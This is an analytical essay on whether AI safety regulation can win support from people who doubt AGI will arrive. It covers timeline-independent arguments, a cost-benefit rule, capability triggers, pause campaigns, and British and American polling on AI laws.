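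Even if all four informative cases fit the prediction, that would prove little. If each had an even chance of fitting, all four would fit by luck one time in 16. The cases also aren't independent, since Marcus and Sanders each appear in more than one. They were included because they were prominent, and fights between famous people attract more coverage than quiet agreements on dull bills.

A larger problem is that none of the sceptics in these cases based their position on the claim that AGI is impossible. Marcus and LeCun doubted a method, Ng doubted the timing, and Sacks and Krishnan disputed predictions that AGI was close. They are hype sceptics and people with long timelines, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how AGI disbelievers behave.

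Records of state legislative hearings could supply better evidence, because they often name the people and groups who supported or opposed each bill. Researchers could take a random sample of AI bills, ask everyone who testified when they expect AGI, with "never" as an option, and compare the answers with the positions they took. The researchers would also need to record each witness's party and employer, because a lobbyist for a chip company may oppose a halt whatever they believe about AGI.

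## Arguments for regulation that do not depend on when AGI arrives

To persuade every sceptic, a timeline-independent argument has to work whether AGI is distant or impossible. An argument for preparing for AGI in 2080 will not persuade someone who is certain it will never exist.

Timeline-independent arguments take four main forms:

1. Present benefit: the measure prevents enough harm from today's AI to justify its cost.
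2. Information: policymakers need what the measure would tell them under any forecast.
3. Lead time: the measure takes years to build, so it will come too late if work starts only when AGI is visibly close.
4. Trigger: the measure takes effect only if a model shows a stated capability.

### When a measure is worth its cost

A simple rule shows who should accept each argument. A measure is worth its cost C if

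B + pL > C

B is the measure's present benefit, meaning the harm it prevents from AI that falls short of AGI. The chance that AGI causes a disaster is p, and L is the loss the measure would avert in that disaster. L is usually much smaller than the disaster's total damage. If a disaster would cause 1,000 units of damage and the measure would prevent a tenth of it, L is 100.

Suppose C is 1 and L is 100. If B is 1.2, even a person with p = 0 should accept the measure, because B alone exceeds C. If B is 0.4, the measure is worthwhile only if 0.4 + 100p is more than 1, so p must be above 0.6%. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving, and a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it does, has a p of 1% and should accept, while someone who agrees about the 5% but gives AGI only a 10% chance of arriving has a p of 0.5% and should refuse.

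If a person puts p at exactly zero, pL is zero however terrible the disaster would be, and only an argument from present benefit can give that person a reason to support the measure. New information about AGI won't change the decisions of someone who is certain about it, and lead time is useless if there is nothing to prepare for. A person who wants disclosures in order to prove everyone else wrong is also seeking a present benefit.

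If a law requires safeguards only once a model can do everything a capable human can, someone who thinks AGI will never arrive will expect companies to pay for some tests but never for the safeguards. That person has no reason to want the law, but little reason to fight it.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to calculations of this kind in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that estimates of p have no sound basis. An insurer can use records of past car accidents, and a poker player can use an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI catastrophes have no comparable records or model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. A policy might also make a disaster more likely, which would make L negative. They also doubt that anyone can quantify the wrong a state does when it limits people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable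 people reject.

The AI Futures Project replies that nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a less speculative risk, has the same problem. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter at 40% or more. The group also recalls that in early March 2020 some people thought a global pandemic was too speculative to worry about because the forecasts relied on unproven assumptions. It argues that being very unsure about a danger doesn't justify acting as if you were certain of safety.

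The rule can be useful even if people disagree about p. A measure breaks even when p equals (C − B)/L, so we can check whether anyone's estimate is below that threshold. If estimates run from 0.1% to 10%, people will disagree about the measure with a B of 0.4, because its threshold of 0.6% falls inside that range. With a B of 0.95, the threshold is 0.05%, and everyone whose estimate is in the range should accept the measure. This comparison doesn't help if people disagree about whether the measure would reduce or increase the danger.

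### Where actual measures fit

Most real measures have more than one argument behind them.

| Measure | Main argument | What it offers someone certain that AGI is impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Present benefit and information | Early warning of hacking and other failures |
| Whistleblower protection | Present benefit and information | Exposure of companies that hide dangers in current models |
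| Outside testing | Information | A check on companies' claims |
| Liability | Present benefit | Compensation for victims and more careful companies |
| Security standards | Lead time | Some protection against theft of today's models |
| Capability thresholds | Trigger | Little benefit, at little cost |

California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that incident reports will keep the authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks", according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. That phrase contains two of these reasons for reporting. Anyone can see the use of a report about an ongoing risk, but a report about an emerging one is useful mainly to people who think the risk might grow.

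The same law requires the largest developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their risk assessments and forbids them to make materially false statements about catastrophic risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that these duties are legally binding, so whistleblower protections apply when a company breaks them. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the protections but welcomes the secure channel for employees to raise concerns. Protecting whistleblowers costs an honest company little, so C stays low under any forecast.

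Liability has a similar advantage, because a company owes damages only if it causes harm. Narayanan and Kapoor note that it can be hard to establish what caused a harm, and that the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful development. Liability is also a weak defence against the worst disasters, because a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

The argument from lead time is strongest for security standards. Anthropic (2026) cites a RAND report on preventing the theft of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. Meeting the report's highest standard, which would stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible". A government that waited for AGI before working toward that standard would start far too late.

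Forecasts can also change faster than anyone can build defences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the site's definition of AGI is less demanding than many others. An official who had planned around the 2070 date would have lost 37 years of expected preparation time. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to pin down a date, and that people should plan for the whole range of plausible dates instead of waiting for certainty.

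The argument from lead time works on people who are unsure when AGI will arrive, but not on someone who is certain it is at least fifty years away, because they can wait forty years before starting a ten-year project. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports limited evidence that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they are asked. If so, the argument would have sounded just as urgent in 1990, and engineers then would probably have prepared for the wrong kind of machine.

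### Rules with a trigger

In the main example in Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), the trigger is an AI model whose advice could give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. A developer with such a model could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not do both would have to stop deploying the model, and probably pause development too.

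Karnofsky presents this as a compromise between people who expect the capability soon and people who think it will take a very long time, "if ever". The first group expects important safeguards soon, and the second expects little beyond tests. The compromise works only if the second group is confident that no model will reach the trigger. For someone who doesn't believe in AGI but still expects AI to become an expert weapons adviser, the safeguards may be expensive, but they also have a large benefit now.

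Triggers have also proved unclear in practice. Anthropic built its safety policy around them in 2023, and reported in February 2026 that preset capability levels were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the results were. Anthropic applied the safeguards despite the uncertainty.

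False alarms like these raise the expected cost for a disbeliever. Suppose testing costs 0.05 and safeguards cost 2. A person who is sure that no model will set off the trigger expects a cost of 0.05. If an ambiguous test has a 10% chance of setting it off by mistake, the expected cost rises fivefold to 0.25.

Developers also have a reason to overlook real warning signs. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company admitted costly safeguards gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold. The 2026 version of the policy dropped the commitment to pause, and Anthropic argued that a company that pauses alone will fall behind less careful rivals. A law could avoid that problem by applying the same threshold to every company, and it could have outside testers decide when a model has reached it.

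### The resilience programme and the reply to it

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm. They reject a compromise between the views of people who expect superintelligence and people who don't, because a measure that protects against one future can do damage in the other. Restricting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate economic power and expose everyone to the same flaws. They therefore prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

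Their programme has four parts:

- protecting institutions that AI could weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, with transparency rules, research on AI risks and more technical experts in government
- direct defences such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection
- spreading AI and its oversight widely, through open models, competition and several regulators instead of one

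Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three "no regret" policies because they expect them to help however AI develops. This assumes that B is larger than C, but they don't estimate either. A disbeliever might well regret money spent on studying risks that never appear. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the fourth part could make a superintelligence harder to control, and they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

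The AI Futures Project agrees with much of this. It supports transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and international cooperation, and describes Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". Most of the remaining disagreement is about what to do when one safety goal conflicts with another, or with economic growth. Narayanan and Kapoor would usually give less weight to the risk of extinction, while the AI Futures Project thinks AI may be the greatest challenge humanity has faced.

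The group also doubts that spreading AI widely would make a society easier to protect. It asks whether a government could tighten sanctions on terrorists more quickly with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. Giving defenders their own AI might not help either, because neither side has a reliable defence if both sides' systems have goals of their own.

The AI Futures Project argues that a crisis fifty years away is still worth preparing for. It points out that people now wish earlier generations had built more houses, borrowed less and used fewer antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that in the early Industrial Revolution it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. Their example is a good reason to avoid detailed rules for machines that nobody can yet describe, but a weaker objection to training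 government experts, who can learn about whatever arrives.

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of the two camps later listed what they agree on. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They think current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons. They also want governments to watch for companies secretly using AI to improve AI rapidly, a practice that even the sceptical side considers dangerous.

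None of these people thinks AGI is impossible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks. The group's agreement shows that some measures make sense to people with very different timelines, but not that those measures would satisfy someone who puts the probability of AGI at zero.

### A pause for every timeline?

A pause is the hardest measure to defend without a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but Elmore (2025) tries to in *Enough about AI timelines*. She leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on the most advanced models until it is safe to proceed. She argues that new forecasts rarely matter to someone with a strong plan, and urges people to choose a "timeline-robust intervention". In her view, a pause would work whether progress is faster or slower than expected, because it doesn't depend on how advanced AI already is.

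Several commenters under Elmore's post disagreed. One noted that timelines affect whether the current US administration will make the most important decisions, which should influence any campaign's political strategy, including hers. Another said that someone campaigning for a pause needs to know how soon alarming incidents will occur and whether they will come before it is too late to act. A third cited the researcher Carl Shulman, who worries that pushing for a pause too early could ruin the chance of getting one when AI is improving extremely quickly.

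Elmore replied that trying to time the campaign perfectly is too clever. She thinks the public needs time to get used to the idea of a pause, and that incidents will increase support for one only if people have already heard of it. Another commenter added that political influence often grows when people use it successfully. That is a good answer if the campaign wins something, but a long series of defeats could have the effect Shulman fears.

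Elmore's argument also starts from the belief that the risk of catastrophe is already "too high and too close", so it depends on the danger being real, though not on its date. Suppose a pause costs 10, its present benefit is 0.4, and L is still 100. Then p has to be above 9.6% for the pause to be worthwhile, compared with 0.6% for the measure that costs 1. A pause can make sense to someone who expects AGI in 2028 or 2040 and still look absurd to someone who thinks it will never arrive.

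### Using the delay before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues for preparation regardless of when AGI arrives. The first model with a dangerous ability is very expensive to build, but the cost of matching it then falls quickly. Without increasingly invasive controls, governments can't indefinitely keep criminals from getting models that can, for example, help a novice attack a power grid. But governments have an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first model with such an ability and when almost anyone can get one.

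Toner suggests using that time to train the operators of critical infrastructure, use the best models for cyberdefence, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. Keeping the newest models private for a while lengthens the buffer, as does forecasting specific dangerous abilities earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more attention to adaptation as a complement to changing what AI systems can do.

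The argument should appeal to someone who doesn't believe in AGI but fears what criminals could do with good software. Its weakness is that the buffer may be too short. Toner wrote that an ability often takes only a couple of years to move from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming chip. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) puts the gap between the most advanced and publicly available abilities at a few months at most. If a defence takes three years to build and the buffer lasts six months, work has to start two and a half years before the first dangerous model exists. Governments would therefore still have to forecast when that model's dangerous ability will arrive, though not when AGI will.

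Toner says her approach may fail if AI advances very fast and several threats arrive together. She also excludes the danger of AI itself taking control. People have long adapted to criminals with better tools, but they have no experience with machines more capable than themselves.

### Too weak or too slow

Measures that everyone can accept may do little about the danger that most worries believers in AGI. Suppose an incident-reporting law costs 1, has a present benefit of 1.2 and would avert a loss of 10 in an AGI disaster, while a pause costs 20, has no present benefit and would avert a loss of 500 in the same disaster.

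| | Net value if p = 0 | Net value if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | +0.2 | +1.2 |
| Pause | −20 | +30 |

Both people should accept the reporting law. But the person with a p of 10% thinks the pause is worth 25 times as much, and would prefer it to the law at any p above about 4%. If campaigners drop the pause to keep sceptics' support, they give up almost everything this person hoped to gain.

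Measures that take years to carry out have a similar problem. In *Common Ground*, three forecasters who expect rapid progress gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that can do virtually everything humans can. A ten-year security programme that began in 2026 would finish in 2036, after all three dates.

One reply is that a reporting law doesn't rule out a pause. It may even make one easier to pass, because reports of serious incidents could raise the p of people who are unsure. The choice also depends on how much campaigning would improve each proposal's chance of passing. If a year of campaigning would raise the reporting law's chance by 60 percentage points and the pause's by 2, the person with a p of 10% should expect more from campaigning for the reporting law (0.72 against 0.6). If it would raise the pause's chance by 3 points instead, they should expect more from campaigning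 for the pause.

Even measures with broad support can be hard to pass. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their 2026 essay that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety researchers, although both camps want all three. They blame the government for being bad at ordinary policymaking, and warn that failing to invest in resilience could force it into harsher and less effective measures later.

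Triggers are a better answer to the charge that such regulation is weak, because they can include a halt to development. Sceptics about AGI might accept a law that stops development when outside testers find a specified danger, since they expect the testers never to find it. People who believe AGI is coming would get a strong measure without having to convince the sceptics. But the law would have to define the danger clearly enough for testers to recognise it in time, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this is difficult.

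### Hiding the main reason

Arguing from present harms can also become dishonest. Toner suspects that some people who want to restrict access to AI talk about hackers and bioterrorists because those threats sound more respectable, though they are at least as worried about an AI takeover. She calls this a "fig leaf". Listeners think these advocates want permanent, intrusive controls, when many want only to delay the spread of new abilities by a year or two. The advocates then sound less credible than if they had argued for what they meant.

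Narayanan and Kapoor saw something similar in the fight over California's 2024 bill. Many scholars who opposed it thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the reasons given for the bill convinced only people who shared its "unstated premises". Trust is also hard to recover. Williams and Freund report that some people lost confidence in Anthropic's promises when they learned that its commitment to pause was less binding than it had seemed.

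Giving sceptics a reason they can accept isn't deceptive if the speaker believes it and is open about their other reasons. A law's sponsors can check whether they have other reasons by asking if they would still want the law if it turned out to have no present benefit. If they would, they should disclose those reasons.

Being open about fears of AGI also helps the people who draft the law. If sponsors justify incident reporting only as consumer protection, the drafters may leave out models that a company uses internally and never sells. People who fear AGI may want the government to know about those models more than any others.

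## How support varies with the measure and the wording

If support for AI laws depended on expecting AGI, laws that make sense only if AGI is coming should be less popular than other laws. The fairest comparison is within a single poll, where the same people answer every question. Even there, the laws usually differ in more than one way. For example, a ban on superintelligence rests on more assumptions about the future than a testing rule does, but it is also more restrictive.

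### Duties and bans in one British poll

In January 2025 YouGov asked 2,344 British adults about measures favoured by ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for strict rules on the most powerful AI. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) reports that 87% would back a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release, and 60% would outlaw "smarter-than-human" models. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) gives figures for other measures but not the exact wording of the questions.

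| Measure | Type | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must prove safety before release | Duty | 87% |
| A government institute must test advanced AI | Duty | 82% |
| Companies are legally accountable for harm from AI | Duty | 82% |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Oversight | 76% |
| Ban on AI that can escape its environment | Ban | 75% |
| Halting the quick development of superintelligence | Halt | 73% |
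| Licensing of AI development | Duty | 71% |
| Ban on AI that can improve itself | Ban | 63% |
| Ban on smarter-than-human AI | Ban | 60% |

The 27-point gap between the top and bottom rows could come from people who think smarter-than-human AI is impossible and see no use in banning it, or from people who expect such AI and want it. Someone who hopes superintelligence will cure cancer, for example, would oppose the ban but still want proof of safety.

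Two other rows help to separate severity from dependence on AGI. A ban on AI that can escape had 15 points more support than an equally severe ban on smarter-than-human AI, and a program can escape without being generally intelligent. Halting the "quick development" of superintelligence had 13 points more support than outlawing it, which sounds more severe but concerns much the same technology. Taken at face value, these differences suggest that severity and dependence on AGI each explain about half of the gap.

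This split is very rough. The 15 points may have little to do with doubt about AGI, because "escape" sounds bad in itself, while "smarter than human" describes an ability that many people would like to use. The severity of the measures doesn't explain the whole ranking either, since licensing is less popular than one of the bans.

Comparing different polls would have been more misleading. NatCen, a British research organisation, found in 2024/25 that 72% of adults supported laws regulating the use of AI. ControlAI found higher support for a ban on AI that can escape, but the difference is more likely to come from how the two surveys asked their questions than from laws on today's AI being less popular.

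A similar requirement to prove safety had less support in the United States. In *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a survey for the American advocacy group Demand Progress, 76% of 2,000 adults said companies should have to prove their systems safe before release, and 12% said they should not. Only 63% believed AI could be used dangerously in the next few years, for example to develop weapons or blackmail users, so at least 13% (76 − 63) wanted proof of safety without saying they believed in that danger.

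### American polls from autumn 2026

In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them. But when the poll offered several options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing it down and 30% chose stopping it. Neither question mentioned AGI, so doubts about AGI are unlikely to explain the 56-point gap between support for the standards and support for stopping development.

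In the same poll, a quarter of respondents were not so concerned, or not concerned at all, that AI could threaten human survival. Even if the 14% of the sample who did not support the standards all belonged to that quarter, it would still contain more supporters (11% of the sample) than opponents (9%), though rounding and sampling error could reverse so small a lead. An unconcerned person may still expect AGI and think it will be harmless.

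Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity while 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Since 86% supported the standards, at least 53% of respondents must have supported them without choosing autonomous agents. This group makes up more than 60% of the standards' supporters, and their main worry does not require AGI.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that voters lean towards worrying more about economic disruption than about AI falling out of human control. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people, but want to slow development rather than stop it.

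The AP-NORC poll from late September asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI, a comparison in which severity plays little part. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half gave those answers for promoting innovation, and slightly fewer did for competing with China.

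People rated preventing loss of control at least as important as protecting jobs, which would be surprising if many of them dismissed loss of control as science fiction. However, someone who thinks AGI is impossible may still want a human to be able to switch off a trading program, and people could rate both goals as important without choosing between them. One truck driver told the Associated Press that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, but he also mentioned *The Terminator*.

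In the same poll, 64% of adults said AI is developing too fast. This is even weaker evidence of what people believe about AGI, because a person could give that answer out of worry about the pace of layoffs. The figure itself looks reliable, since Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% in February, although 16% of its respondents said they were not sure.

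Strict measures can divide people even when they cover only present uses of AI. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten Americans would let an unsupervised AI make the final decision on who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. But Americans are split on whether AI should be used in such decisions at all, with between 45% and 54% saying it shouldn't.

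### When the question includes an objection or an alternative

The most useful American poll for studying wording comes from the AI Policy Institute, which has a stake in the result. Its founder set it up to advocate for oversight of AI that would reduce catastrophic risks, according to the institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation*. In June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels, and it published every question in full in *AI Toplines* (2026).

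| Measure | Form of the question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies show they can control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| Safety guardrails instead of no regulation | Choice of two | 78% | 8% |
| Companies must test the most powerful AI before release | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 71% | 13% |
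| Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 69% | 14% |
| Required instead of voluntary government review | Choice of two | 65% | 22% |
| Government tests for national security risks | Support or oppose, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 23% |

The measure most obviously about AGI ranks second, 13 points ahead of whistleblower protection. If support depended on belief in AGI, one would expect it to rank lower. But voters read no objection to the statement about smarter-than-human AI, and agreement bias would have raised the result, while voters asked about whistleblowers read that the bill could lead to costly legal disputes and leaks of proprietary information.

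Someone who thinks AGI is impossible can also easily agree with the statement, expecting the rule never to matter. It would stop companies from building smarter-than-human AI only "until they can demonstrate they can control them". As Perrigo describes it, the British question about outlawing smarter-than-human AI had no such condition, which may partly explain why it drew only 60% support.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, says that most policy questions paired each option with its strongest objection. The question behind the 78% was an exception; it described guardrails as a way to keep AI from evading human control or helping to make bioweapons, and mentioned no costs. The question about required or voluntary review gave no arguments for either. In the eight support-or-oppose questions that included the critics' case, support ranged from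 55% to 71%.

Two questions about testing show how much wording can matter. 71% of respondents supported a bill requiring companies to test their own models, while 59% supported testing by government experts. This 12-point gap is as large as the one in Britain between support for proof of safety and support for a ban on AI that can escape. Democrats account for much of the gap on testing. They supported company testing as often as Republicans did (72% each), but only 56% of them supported government testing, compared with 65% of Republicans. Many Democrats may have been reluctant to give the Trump administration more power, a reason unrelated to AGI.

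The order of the questions could also have affected the answers. If voters answered in the published order, they had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks several times before they chose between guardrails and no regulation. According to the report, the institute used split samples to test some of its wordings, but the toplines list no separate sample sizes for those questions.

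The survey's comparisons with a ban are more informative. The ban would prohibit building AI more powerful than existing systems until research proves that such systems would be safe. Voters preferred it to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred guardrails to the ban by 66% to 21%. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% of voters (63 − 21), or two thirds of the ban's apparent supporters, chose it only when the alternative was no regulation.

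The ban covers anything more powerful than today's models, so people can understand what it would do without believing in AGI. The greater support for guardrails than for the ban is therefore better evidence that people dislike severe measures than that they doubt AGI. It is also a reason for caution about the 64% who supported an immediate pause in the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), since some of them might have preferred a milder measure.

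Opposition to data centres changes in a similar way. Offered a choice between banning new data centres in their community and allowing them with no rules specific to AI, 57% of voters chose the ban and 21% chose to allow them. When the alternative was data centres with AI guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the regulated option. The guardrails covered safety, security, transparency, extreme risks and support for workers, so the result can't show which of these reduced support for the ban. They did not cover electricity or water, the reasons opponents of data centres gave most often in Quinnipiac's March poll, which may be why 38% still chose the ban.

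Near-unanimous support for AI rules can depend on not specifying who would make them. Gallup found that 97% of Americans agreed AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When asked who should make the rules, 54% said the US government and 53% said companies working together. But 80% in the same survey wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, according to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026). So at least a quarter of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules but had not said it should make them.

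### The same law with different reasons

Comparing support for different measures cannot show which arguments persuade people, because the measures also differ in their drawbacks. A better test would give people different reasons for the same law. No published experiment appears to compare arguments about present harms with arguments about extinction or AGI for the same AI law. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines come close, but their main article reports only how people rated the harms.

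Such an experiment would be simple to design. Participants would first say whether they think AGI will ever exist. They would then all read about the same law, such as one requiring outside testing of the most capable models. One group would read that testing can catch models that help criminals commit fraud or hack hospitals. A second group would read that it can catch a model that might escape control and surpass humans. A third would read only what the law does.

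The most interesting result is the difference between the two arguments' effects among people who answer "never". To detect a difference of 0.2 SD reliably, researchers need about 390 disbelievers per argument. If 14% of the public are firm disbelievers, the two argument groups alone require about 5,600 participants (780/0.14). A smaller experiment could show which argument works better for the public as a whole but provide almost no evidence about disbelievers.

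### What climate research suggests

Researchers have studied the same problem for longer in climate policy, where some people reject the main reason for a measure but might accept another.

Bain and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting pro-environmental action in climate change deniers*, surveyed 155 people who denied climate change. Those who thought climate action would make society more caring, or advance the economy and technology, intended to do more for the environment. In a later experiment with 347 participants, messages about either benefit led to stronger intentions to act than a message about avoiding the risks of climate change.

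If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 116 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.37 SD. That is more than twice the effect of the pessimistic statement in the AI experiment by Battiston and colleagues. When a small experiment finds a clear effect, the estimate is often too large, because a smaller estimate would not have stood out from chance. So the three-group experiment is better evidence that other benefits can influence sceptics than of how large that influence is.

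Bain and colleagues (2016) later surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Believing that climate action would bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring community, was about as strongly related to acting as believing that climate change is important. The relationship was similar whether or not people were convinced that climate change was real. This study was much larger, but it measured an association, and people who already want to act may look for extra reasons to do so.

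In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, Bernauer and McGrath (2016) found that justifying emissions cuts by benefits other than reducing climate risk did not reliably raise support. Their two survey experiments, with 1,675 participants in total, compared the climate-risk argument with arguments about innovation and green jobs, stronger communities, and better health. They concluded that it was sensible to keep climate risk as the main argument.

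Bernauer and McGrath's experiments could have missed small effects. Even with both experiments pooled and the participants divided evenly among the four justifications, there are only about 420 people for each, enough to detect differences of about 0.19 SD. Messages about AI have had smaller effects than that. The two studies also measured different outcomes, with Bain and colleagues looking at deniers' intentions to act and Bernauer and McGrath at the public's support for policies. If deniers are a small part of the sample, a message could move them and leave the average unchanged.

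AI policy most resembles climate policy in the case of a pause, which, like a carbon tax, imposes a clear burden now to avoid a harm that some people think will never happen. The comparison is weaker for developer duties. Safety testing is partly meant to catch models that help hackers, whereas green jobs are a side effect of cutting emissions. People who don't believe in AGI can therefore accept one of the law's main purposes without any reframing.

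A new argument also has less room to raise support for measures that are already as popular as independent safety standards. Party loyalty may get in the way less often. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked Americans whether Kamala Harris would have done a better job than Donald Trump in eight policy areas, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was smallest on AI regulation, though it was still 65 points. An argument about present harms might therefore have a better chance with AGI disbelievers than an argument about green jobs has with climate sceptics, but this is an inference from a different subject.

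### Approval and votes

A law that 86% of people support may decide very few votes. A poll about AI draws people's attention to that issue, while in an election they choose between candidates who differ on taxes, immigration, abortion and much else.

Suppose 2% of a law's supporters would change their vote over it, compared with 20% of its opponents. If 86% of voters favour the law and 9% oppose it, 1.7% of all voters would change their vote because they support it and 1.8% because they oppose it. A politician who knew this would have no electoral reason to vote for the law, despite its 77-point lead.

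None of these polls measures how many votes would change. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can predict this without intending to base their own vote on it. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans thought it "very important" for the country to establish guardrails for AI. That shows stronger feeling than simple approval, but it doesn't compare AI with other issues.

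Voters who badly want AI regulated also need to see a difference between the candidates or parties before they can vote for it. Labow reports that 23% of adults trust the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trust the Republicans more, and 39% say neither party can do a good job. In Annenberg's survey, 24% of Americans thought Harris would have handled AI regulation about as well as Trump, a larger share than for any other policy area.

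Data centres may be an exception, because a voter can see one being built and ask candidates whether they would stop it. The Associated Press reported in October that data centres had become a prominent issue in major races before the midterm elections. In Annenberg's survey, 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, and 31% strongly opposed them. Voters can therefore take a position on the most visible AI issue in election campaigns without having an opinion about AGI.

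A disbeliever and someone who expects AGI in five years may both say they support safety testing, while only one of them would abandon a preferred candidate over it. Pollsters could measure this difference in priority by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country, without giving them a list. They could also show voters pairs of invented candidates whose party, economic policy and position on AI vary at random, then calculate how much the position on AI changes the vote. Asking the same people whether AGI will ever exist would show whether disbelievers give AI less weight.
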